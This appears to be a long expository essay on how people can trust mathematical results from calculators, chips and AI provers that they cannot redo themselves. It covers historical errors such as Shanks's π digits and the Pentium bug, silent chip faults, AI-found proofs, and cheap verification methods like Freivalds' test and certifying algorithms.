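# Relying on machines whose work people cannot fully check: calculators, proof assistants and AI provers

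## Computing, checking and proving: the background

For decades people have relied on many mathematical results from calculators and search programs, and since 2025 AI systems have been finding proofs that mathematicians had looked for and missed. People who rely on such results usually cannot redo the work, and sometimes cannot even read it through. Their other options depend on the kind of result, and a factorisation done by hand in 1903 illustrates the differences.

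### Cole's factorisation

On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a professor at Columbia University, gave the American Mathematical Society the factors of a 21-digit number. Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) ends with them:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

In 1644, the French friar Marin Mersenne listed this number among those of the form 2^n − 1 that he claimed were prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and themselves. PrimePages' *193707721* notes that Édouard Lucas proved him wrong in 1876 by showing that the number is composite (a product of smaller numbers), but did not find its factors.

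Cole first narrowed the possible factors using remainders. Any factor of 2^67 − 1 must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608, and each further condition of this kind rules out about half of the remaining candidates. He searched the first sixteen million numbers this way and found nothing, because the smaller factor is above 193 million. He then looked for two squares, a² and b², whose difference is 2^67 − 1, since a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b). He used conditions on remainders to narrow the search to values of a of the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, and x = 287 worked. The two factors are a − b and a + b, where a is 381,015,982,504 and b is 380,822,274,783.

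Cole's search was long, but exactly how long is uncertain. The usual figure, "three years of Sundays", comes from the mathematician and popular writer Eric Temple Bell, who claimed that Cole told him in person. Bell also said that Cole gave the lecture in silence, multiplying the numbers out on the blackboard, and was applauded. The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, knows of no other source for the figure and points out that the Society's *Bulletin* mentions no ovation.

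Checking the result requires multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one. With a pencil, this takes 108 single-digit products and many additions, which is at most an hour's work. Anyone who also doubts the 21-digit number can compute it by doubling 2 sixty-six times and subtracting 1.

So computing an answer and checking one are different activities, and they can differ hugely in cost. To compute an answer is to run a procedure that outputs a result, with or without any evidence that the result is right. To check it is to test a given result by some separate procedure. The person who multiplies Cole's factors needs to know nothing about remainders or squares, and needs no opinion about whether Cole was careful. If he had seen the two numbers in a dream, the multiplication would be just as good. (It settles only what it tests, of course. It shows that 2^67 − 1 is composite and has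 these two factors. Whether the factors are themselves prime is another claim, and needs a check of its own.)

Cole reports that Lucas had announced from his calculations that both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are composite. He was right about the first, but 2^89 − 1 is prime. Lucas had no factors of either number for a reader to check, so anyone who could not repeat his calculations had exactly the same grounds for believing the false claim as the true one.

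### Why a billion cases do not prove a claim about all numbers

Cole's equation concerns a single number, but much of mathematics concerns infinitely many, and since antiquity people have been tempted to settle such claims by trying cases. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Euclid proved that 2^(n−1) × (2^n − 1) is perfect whenever 2^n − 1 is prime. A few centuries later, Nicomachus of Gerasa worked from four perfect numbers, 6, 28, 496 and 8,128. Corry uses the two men to contrast proving a theorem with collecting instances. Nicomachus claimed, among other things, that the nth perfect number has n digits, which is false because the fifth, 33,550,336, has eight.

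A pattern can hold for far more than four cases and still fail. One example concerns how many prime factors a whole number has, counting repeats: 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three, an odd count. In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya considered the pattern that, for every x from 2 onwards, at least as many of the whole numbers up to x have an odd count as have an even count. Mathematicians call this the Pólya conjecture, although Pólya did not assert it and only showed what would follow if it were true. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the pattern must fail somewhere. Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, then used a computer to check every x up to a billion. The pattern holds from 2 to 906,150,256 and first fails at 906,150,257.

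The failures are also easy to miss. All those below a billion fall in one stretch of fewer than 340,000 numbers, after which the pattern holds again for the rest of Tanaka's range. Someone testing random values of x below a billion would have had at best about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting a counterexample on each try. Even testing every number up to a billion leaves infinitely many untested, and those need not follow the same pattern. A related conjecture about prime factors, named after Franz Mertens, had extensive computational support when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. They proved that a counterexample exists without finding one.

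Mathematicians treat confirmed cases as evidence, but not as proof. A well-known example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Computer calculations have confirmed it for all prime exponents up to 12,000,000, Corry writes, but Andrew Wiles's proof from the mid-1990s covers every exponent greater than 2.

Trying every case proves a theorem when the number of cases is finite and someone has shown that there are no others. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps, this way with a computer's help. Such a proof still needs a separate argument that the list of cases is complete, because trying cases, however many, cannot establish that.

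### Axioms, proofs and formal proofs

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, as a starting point. One of the usual axioms for whole numbers is that two different numbers never have the same next number. A proof is a chain of steps that leads from axioms, or from statements already proved from them, to the statement being proved. Each step follows logically from what came before.

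A short one, for a fact that Pietro Cataldi recognised around 1603, runs as follows. The claim is that 2^n − 1 can be prime only if n is prime. Suppose n is composite, so that n = a × b with a and b both greater than 1. Then

2^n − 1 = (2^a − 1) × (2^(a(b−1)) + 2^(a(b−2)) + … + 2^a + 1)

and anyone can confirm this by multiplying out the right-hand side, where everything cancels except the first term and the last. Both factors are greater than 1, so 2^n − 1 is composite. For n = 6, with a = 2 and b = 3, this gives 63 = 3 × 21. Three lines of algebra have dealt with infinitely many values of n, which Tanaka's computer could not have done in any length of time. (They are no help with 2^67 − 1, because 67 is prime. For that number somebody had to do the arithmetic.)

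Even this proof leaves things out. "Multiplying out" depends on the ordinary laws of arithmetic, which are themselves proved from the axioms, and no mathematician would write those proofs down here. Longer proofs leave out far more. Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages, drew on many earlier published results and took months to verify, according to Bailey's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The proof's first version, from 1993, contained an error. Nobody can check everything they depend on so thoroughly. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a resulting "trust bottleneck", in which mathematicians tend to build on papers by people they know or from journals they trust.

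A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language, with enough detail that every step can be checked by rule, without understanding the subject. The sentence it proves, written in the same language, is called the formal statement. People, and now AI systems, use software called a proof assistant to write formal statements and proofs and have them checked. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant, and others include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Turning ordinary mathematics into this form is called formalisation. It is so laborious that specialists expected formalising Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but an AI system completed it in August 2026.

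Formal proof does not make a theorem worth having. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, remarks in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will readily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. But formal proof lets people check general statements in the way Cole's factors let them check a claim about one number. The check does not depend on how anyone found the proof or whether they were careful.

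### Where machines exceed people

Speed is the oldest advantage of calculating machines. In 1932 the number theorist Derrick Henry Lehmer built a machine with rapidly spinning wheels and a photoelectric detector to factor large numbers. Working on 2^93 − 1, it tried ten million candidates in several minutes. Corry cites a calculation that a man working ten hours a day, at Lehmer's allowance of six minutes per trial, would have taken some three hundred years "if he did not get stale".

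Machines can also keep track of far more separate pieces than a person can, without skipping any. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checking program went through all 1,484,729 declarations (roughly, definitions and proved statements) on which the result depends and found no errors. Within five days, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), other Anthropic researchers had published a version of about 76,000 lines, or 1,900 pages at forty lines to the page.

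Using machines to find new arguments is much newer, and it began modestly. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, and Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to get about 100 of them marked as solved since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, which can save people time by turning up a forgotten solution but does not produce a new argument.

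On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems out of the 4,000 it had given them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot. At first, only 127 of the solved problems came with code that a computer could check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that within three days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 accompanying papers because of a misplaced minus sign. A system that solves long-standing problems can still make elementary mistakes, and a reader who cannot follow its argument has little chance of noticing them.

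### What a person can go on

Anyone can check Cole's result by multiplying, but the Riemann proof has no check that simple. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the day after Alpöge's announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. The article concedes that using one computer to check another's work sounds circular.

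Where no formal proof exists, people have to check the work by reading it. Mathematicians who looked at an AI system's 166-page solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, told NPR that they believed it was correct but could learn very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). That was a single manuscript, and the whole field was paying attention to it. Faced with more than seven hundred manuscripts, an algebraic topologist complained to Quanta Magazine that mathematicians must now either check everything OpenAI produces or concede that it has proved all of these conjectures, and that they lack the resources to check it all.

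Most people who use a mathematical result are in a worse position than that topologist. They may be able to run a quick test, or they may have a verdict from a checking program, or only the word of an expert or the reputation of whoever built the machine. Lucas's two announcements show how little a good reputation guarantees about a particular answer. What evidence can people rely on when they cannot redo the work, and how good is it?

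## How calculators and computers go wrong, and how people rely on them

The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. William Shanks, one of the best, calculated π by hand, on and off, for more than twenty years. By 1873 he had published 707 decimal places, but only the first 527 are right, and nobody noticed the error until the 1940s. Machines now do this kind of work and make far fewer mistakes than Shanks did, but some of their mistakes are of kinds he never had to worry about.

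### Shanks's 707 digits

Shanks used a formula that John Machin discovered in 1706:

π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …

Three terms of each series, calculated to five decimal places, give 3.14152 for pi. Shanks needed 506 terms of the first series, each to 709 places. Hayes (2014) estimates in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* that writing out the positive terms alone as one addition would fill a sheet two metres wide and one metre high.

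Shanks's first 530 places of π appeared in January 1853, and William Rutherford, who had taught him as a boy, confirmed 440 of them. That spring Shanks extended the value to 607 places for a book. His first mistake is where the two calculations meet, in the 530th place of arctan(1/5). Machin's formula for π multiplies that series by 16, so the error affects π from the 528th place. Hayes thinks it was a copying slip. One term of the series repeats every 210 digits, so Shanks could extend it without arithmetic, and he seems to have left out a zero as he copied. He made at least three more mistakes in the next 80 places. Twenty years later he extended the faulty value by another hundred places.

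In 1944 D. F. Ferguson of the Royal Naval College at Dartmouth began calculating π from a different formula, and found that his digits differed from Shanks's from the 528th place on. The mismatch alone did not show which of them was wrong. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, he rechecked his own work and the disagreement remained. MacTutor's *A chronology of π* credits him with calculating 710 places by January 1947, using a desk calculator. Two years later ENIAC, an early electronic computer, calculated 2,037 places.

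### Rounding

A desk calculator has a limited number of digits, so it has to round whatever does not fit. Most computers do this in floating point, a format that stores a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much as people write 6.02 × 10^23.

Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and someone asks it for √1001 − √1000. The two roots are 31.63858… and 31.62277…, which the machine rounds to 31.64 and 31.62. It subtracts and gets 0.02, which is more than a quarter larger than the right answer, 0.015807…, even though the machine did each step as accurately as four digits allow. The subtraction was exact, but it cancelled the leading digits that the two roots share and left only the last digits, where the rounding errors were.

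Real machines keep more digits, so the problem is rarer, but it still occurs. Nearly all of them follow a standard from 1985. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains that, under this standard, each basic operation should be accurate to the last binary digit. The usual 64-bit format holds 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. The number 10^16 + 1 does not fit, so the machine stores 10^16 instead and calculates √(10^16 + 1) − √(10^16) as 0. The true value is about 0.000000005.

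Repeating the sum on a second computer doesn't help, because any machine that follows the standard in the usual way will also answer 0. Rewriting √1001 − √1000 as the equal expression 1/(√1001 + √1000) does help, because it removes the subtraction. The four-digit machine then gets 1/63.26 = 0.01581, which is correct to every digit it can show. But someone has to suspect the first answer before they will look for a better formula.

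### The Pentium division bug

Rounding errors come from arithmetic units that work as designed. In 1994 Intel was selling a processor, the Pentium, whose design was wrong. The best-known example is one division:

4,195,835 / 3,145,727 = 1.333820449… (correct)

4,195,835 / 3,145,727 = 1.333739068… (flawed Pentium)

The 486, Intel's processor before the Pentium, did long division in binary, one digit of the quotient at a time. The Pentium got two binary digits per step by working in base 4. At each step it took the first few bits of the divisor and of what remained of the dividend, and looked up the next quotient digit in a table. The digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Because they could be negative, a later digit could correct for one that was slightly too large, but later digits could not correct for a 0 in place of a 2. The table had 2,048 cells, and five that should have held 2 held 0.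 Because of how the chip added numbers, only about one random division in 9 billion reached one of those five cells.

Intel blamed a script that had dropped the five entries from the table. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table from the transistors of a real chip under a microscope. Sixteen entries are missing, eleven of them harmless. All sixteen lie along a boundary that someone had drawn in the wrong place, which points to a mistake in the mathematics rather than a copying error.

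Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Lynchburg, Virginia, ran into the bug while using several computers to count primes and add up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13, which differ by 2). As a check, his program also recalculated other people's published figures. On 13 June 1994 his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published one (Nicely 2011, *Pentium FDIV flaw*).

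Nicely looked for the fault in his own code, which ran to about 3,000 lines. He found a real bug in his compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), fixed what he could and started again. On 4 October he found a new discrepancy. A sum of reciprocals from his Pentium differed from the same sum on a 486 by far more than rounding could explain. He narrowed the range to a single pair of primes and saw that the Pentium was getting 1/824,633,702,441 wrong. He then got the same wrong answer using another programming language, a spreadsheet, a colleague's Pentium and finally one on display in an office supply shop.

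He had taken good precautions, but one of them failed. He had computed every reciprocal twice, once with the Pentium's floating-point unit and once with separate high-precision software, and the two sums differed by less than the noise he expected. The software also relied on the floating-point unit in a few places, so its reciprocals were slightly wrong too. The comparison with a different chip exposed the fault.

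Intel had already found the bug in its own tests that May and had quietly corrected the design. It said a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated one every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Nicely's view was closer to Intel's. He estimated that software was between a thousand and a million times more likely than the chip to cause a wrong result on a Pentium. Customers were still angry, and in December Intel agreed to replace every flawed processor. In January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million.

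More testing could not have ruled out such bugs, because a single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*). Intel increasingly turned to formal verification, proving mathematically that a circuit design meets a written specification for every input. Bentley reports in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* that Intel maintained more than 10,000 such proofs for the Pentium 4, launched in 2000. They exposed over 100 bugs, and Bentley believes that no other check before manufacture would have caught about 20 of them. One of these affected multiplication when the chip was rounding upwards. Random inputs would have triggered it about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts, and Bentley thought it could have led to another recall.

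For the later Core i7, Kaivola and colleagues went further and dropped most conventional testing of the part of the chip that does calculations. The verification work took about twenty person-years. Three bugs still got through to the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any part of the processor. One was in logic that the team had not yet verified, another escaped because the specification was incomplete, and the third escaped because the circuit met a specification that was wrong.

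### Chips that fail silently

A proof that a chip's design is correct does not rule out defects in individual chips. Manufacturers test every chip, but large data centres have found that too many bad ones pass. Some of these crash, which is easy to notice. Others give wrong results without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces rows missing from a database to one such processor, in which one core computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156.

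*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million are defective despite passing the factory's tests, while the industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 per million give wrong results without signalling an error, with a range from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. The paper treats these figures as lower bounds. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) also reports a rate of about one device in a thousand. Faults caused by stray radiation flipping a bit, an older and better-known problem, had fallen to about one per million devices.

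The one-in-a-thousand figure is the share of chips that are faulty, but a person relying on an answer wants to know how often answers are wrong. Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025), in *Veritas*, noted that no public data on this existed for large fleets. Such errors are hard to count because nothing signals them, a problem summed up in a post on Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, as "how to measure the silence?" Mitra and colleagues partly answered the question by running test programs on processors already known to be faulty. The median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one about every 1,200 hours. If every faulty chip behaved like the median one and everyday work were like the tests, a fleet of a million chips, a thousand of them faulty, would produce around twenty wrong outputs a day. For a person with one laptop, the chance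 that its chip is not faulty is 999 in 1,000.

Silent errors do most of their damage in arithmetic. Chatzopoulos and colleagues explain that a fault in the circuits that decode instructions will usually crash the program, whereas a fault in a floating-point unit mostly just changes the numbers. Floating-point units also tend to have little or no built-in error checking, because checking would slow them down.

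These faults are also erratic, unlike the Pentium's, which gave the same wrong quotient every time. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, tested over 3,000 Google servers that were suspect or known to be defective. Their method runs an instruction twice in quick succession on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The outputs can differ on a defective chip because the result depends on what else the processor has just been doing. These checks caught 39 per cent more defective servers than checking only the final output of the same programs. Of the 100 servers they identified, only one reproduced its error when they ran the failing instruction by itself. An engineer who reruns a suspicious calculation by itself will therefore usually see the right answer, and may well conclude that nothing was wrong.

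### Repeating the work by a different route

Repeating a calculation on the same machine can catch an erratic fault, but a flawed Pentium would have given the same wrong answer again. Using a different make of chip would have exposed the Pentium's error, but not the rounding error in √(10^16 + 1) − √(10^16). Nicely advises running safety-critical work in duplicate, preferably on different processors, operating systems and application software. Using a different formula as well, as Ferguson did, guards against still more errors.

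A full second calculation is expensive when the first took months. Record computations of π have passed 300 trillion digits, and the people who run them use a shortcut. In 1995 Simon Plouffe, working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, discovered that

π = Σ (1/16^k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The powers of 16 make it possible to calculate distant base-16 digits of π without calculating the earlier ones. Multiplying every term by 16^n shifts the point n places, so the fractional part of the result gives the digits after position n. A typical term is then 16^(n−k)/(8k+1). Its fractional part depends only on the remainder when 16^(n−k) is divided by 8k+1, and repeated squaring gives that remainder quickly without handling huge numbers.

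The main computation uses a different series and works out every digit. The team then calculates a few digits at the very end with Plouffe's formula and compares them. An error almost anywhere in the main computation would change the final digits, and if those were effectively random, sixteen of them would match by luck about once in 2 × 10^19 times. If someone in 1873 had been able to work out Shanks's last ten digits separately, they would have found his error without redoing the other 697. The conversion from base 16 to decimal comes after this comparison and needs its own check.

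Interval arithmetic handles rounding differently, by replacing every number with a pair of bounds. The machine always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value cannot fall outside them. On the four-digit machine, √1001 lies in [31.63, 31.64] and √1000 in [31.62, 31.63]. The smallest possible difference is 31.63 − 31.63 and the largest is 31.64 − 31.62, so the answer is [0, 0.02]. This answer is correct but imprecise, and anyone can see the imprecision from the width of the interval. Plain rounding gave 0.02 with no sign that even the first digit was wrong. With the better formula, the sum of the roots lies in [63.25, 63.27] and its reciprocal in [0.01580, 0.01582], which is narrow enough to use.

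The bounds hold as long as the machine does its arithmetic correctly. A flawed Pentium could have returned bounds that did not contain the true quotient. The bounds also do not help someone who has typed in the wrong formula.

### What people do when a calculator is wrong

In everyday use, wrong answers often come from the user pressing the wrong key or choosing the wrong operation. The calculator itself works correctly, so catching the mistake depends largely on the user noticing that the answer looks odd.

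In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students an onscreen calculator that they had programmed to show wrong answers to some problems. Their experiments involved 482 undergraduates at two American universities. In one problem, about the age in 1994 of a woman born in 1945, the calculator showed 114 instead of 49. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* reports that 47 per cent of respondents gave no sign of suspicion.

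Smaller errors are easier to miss. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much* describes a version of the test in which the calculator gives the age in 1994 of someone born in 1942 as 60 instead of 52. About one in five of the 120 students who took that test noticed anything wrong, and only four said at the end that they thought the calculator was at fault. Most of those who noticed apparently did not blame the calculator. They may have assumed they had mistyped, which would usually be the better guess outside a laboratory.

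Students were more likely to notice the calculator's errors when the problem was about something concrete, such as a person's age, and those who were more at ease with numbers caught more of the errors. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an incentive for good performance, the students solved the problems more accurately but became no more suspicious of the calculator. This is some evidence against the hope that people will check more carefully when more is at stake, although the incentive was small compared with the stakes of calculating a dose of medicine or the load on a bridge. Anyone who knows roughly how long people live would be suspicious of an age of 114, but no such everyday knowledge would help them spot an error in the 528th digit of π.

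### What trust in a calculator rests on

Even so, people are nearly always right to trust their calculators. Manufacturers test them, billions of answers have turned out fine, and engineers know how the circuits work and have proved some of them correct. These are good reasons to expect the next answer to be right, but they are weaker evidence about any one answer than they may seem. Someone who tried a billion random divisions on a flawed Pentium would have had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no error, yet the chip would still have got 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 wrong. Intel's proofs apply to the design, and a given machine may contain the one chip in a thousand that doesn't work as designed.

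Agreement between independent methods is the strongest of the usual grounds for trusting a computed answer, because it concerns that particular answer. But it is good evidence only to the extent that the methods are independent, which is hard to be sure of. Nicely knew his program thoroughly and still did not realise that his two methods used the same floating-point unit.

Pentium users could check a division themselves. Dividing by a number and then multiplying by it should return the original number, so 4,195,835 − 3,145,727 × (4,195,835 / 3,145,727) should be 0. On a flawed Pentium it came to 256. Anyone could run this test in a spreadsheet without knowing about lookup tables, and it showed whether this particular quotient was badly wrong. Division is easy to check, and for many harder problems whoever finds the answer can supply an easy check along with it.

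## Answers that are cheaper to check than to find

Checking a division by multiplying back takes about as much work as the division did. For many other problems, such as finding Cole's factors, checking an answer takes a tiny fraction of the work of finding it. A party with little computing power (the verifier) can then rely on an answer from a party with a lot of it (the prover).

### A counterexample in a single post

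On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who four months later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is 216 characters long, according to Human Progress. The general form of the conjecture dates from 1939. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, whose title comes from the post, describes proofs claimed by well-known mathematicians, all of which turned out to contain subtle errors.

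The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of n numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The partial derivatives of such a map are the rates at which each output changes with each input. The Jacobian determinant is a single number computed from all of them, and it measures how much the map stretches volume near a given point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and is not zero, a second polynomial map undoes the first. Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

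u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to confirm two things. The first is that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which means working out nine partial derivatives and multiplying out their determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels. Cook (2026) calls this "tedious but simple" in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. At the point (1, −1, 0), for instance, the derivatives of u are −1, 1 and 0, those of v are −6, 4 and 0, and those of w are 8, −3 and −1. The determinant is −1 × ((−1) × 4 − 1 × (−6)) = −2.

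The other is that two different points land in the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term with an x or a y in it vanishes. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

This map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to two different points. Within two days, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026) had used the proof assistant Isabelle to check both facts and to confirm that the map sends a third point to (−1/4, 0, 0) as well.

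Readers could confirm the counterexample before anyone had explained why it works. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) dates the geometric explanation to 23 July, when the mathematician Speyer showed that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Leaving extra coordinates unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

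Instead of multiplying out the determinant, a reader can test it at random points. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 14, so if it were not −2 everywhere, a point whose coordinates are random whole numbers from 1 to a million would give −2 with a probability of at most 14 in a million. This follows from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which says that two different polynomials of low degree rarely agree at a random point. Two or three such tests would persuade most people but would not be a proof.

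### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomized test for checking matrix multiplication in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry of the product AB comes from multiplying the entries in a row of A by the matching entries in a column of B and adding the results. Multiplying two n × n matrices this way takes n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in all.

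Suppose someone supplies a matrix C and claims that C = AB. Freivalds' test tosses a coin for each of n positions to get a column r of zeros and ones. It then computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]

where the last entry of C should be 50. There are four possible columns r:

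| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

A claimed matrix product AB = C can be checked by tossing a coin to set each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1, then testing whether A(Br) − Cr is zero. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible vectors expose the error, whatever the size of the matrices or the number of wrong entries. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof. A wrong C means that AB − C has a non-zero entry d somewhere. Once every coin except the one for d's column has been tossed, the last coin determines whether d is added to the result for its row, so at most one of the two possible results is zero. A wrong product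 therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and k independent rounds with probability at most 2^−k, which is below one in a million for twenty rounds.

The verifier has to keep the coin tosses secret until C is fixed. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C and still pass. The test also assumes exact arithmetic. In floating point, rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the format allows, so the verifier must decide how large a difference to tolerate.

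### What multiplying costs

Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, so the work grows as n². Only the product with A requires multiplying numbers. The other two need only additions, because r contains only zeros and ones. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take 2 billion multiplications, while multiplying the matrices by the school method takes a trillion.

There are faster methods of multiplying matrices. The best possible methods would take roughly n^ω arithmetic operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices when n is large, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is below 2.81. The best bound was about 2.371 until October 2026, when OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, gave a version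 of the proof for every number system with the four usual operations of arithmetic. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm, which OpenAI's proof had not.

On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the company formalised the result in Lean. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September that ω is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result.

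The figures n² and n^2.25 are very nearly comparable, because both count exact arithmetic operations, each as one step however long the numbers are. But ω refers to programs of the kind that Filmus (2017) describes in *Fast matrix multiplication*: a fixed list of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that produces every entry of the product. Freivalds' test also makes random choices and compares numbers, and it outputs only a yes or a no. The lower bound on multiplying therefore leaves open how few steps a check could take without randomness.

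Chen uses a model that counts each arithmetic operation and each comparison as one step, and proves that any check of AB = C that uses no randomness and is right for all real matrices takes on the order of n^ω steps, now known to be n^2.25, just as multiplying does. (Chen credits generative AI with the core of the proof.) Freivalds' test takes on the order of n² steps in the same model once the coins have been tossed. The saving therefore comes entirely from randomness, which brings a small chance of accepting a wrong answer.

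For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is only ten times n^2, so twenty rounds of checking would take more steps than the multiplication. In practice the gap between multiplying and checking is far wider, because nobody multiplies matrices in close to n^2.25 steps. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which its method would be competitive.

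### Certificates

Freivalds' test can check a matrix product from any source. In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such tests, which they called program checking. A checker tests a program's output for one particular input. It may run the program on other inputs to do this, but it never examines the program's code.

Programs can also be written to make their output easier to check. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that provides extra information with each output, called a certificate, that lets the user check the output without repeating the work.

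Greatest common divisors are the example in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013). Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 1,071 and 462 is 21. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. (If the program had wrongly answered 7, the two divisions would have come out just as well.) A certifying program also outputs the numbers −3 and 7, because

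21 = (−3) × 1,071 + 7 × 462

The equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 shows that no common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is larger than 21, because any number that divides both must also divide 21. No pair of whole-number multipliers gives the wrong answer, 7. The program finds the multipliers with little extra computation while it works out the greatest common divisor.

In *Certifying Algorithms*, Kurt Mehlhorn traces the concept back to al-Khwarizmi's check on multiplication. Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted it in 1995 as the design principle of LEDA, a large software library. In a long 2010 survey, Mehlhorn, Ross McConnell and two colleagues argued that every algorithm should be certifying. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) summarises their two demands: it should be obvious why a valid certificate proves the answer right, and easy to check that a certificate is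 valid.

When the check fails, the user learns only that something is wrong, because the answer may be correct and the certificate faulty. A successful check means the user can trust the answer even if the main program has bugs, as long as the checker is correct. A checker is usually short enough to read, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* describes a method for proving checkers correct.

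### NP: short certificates for "yes"

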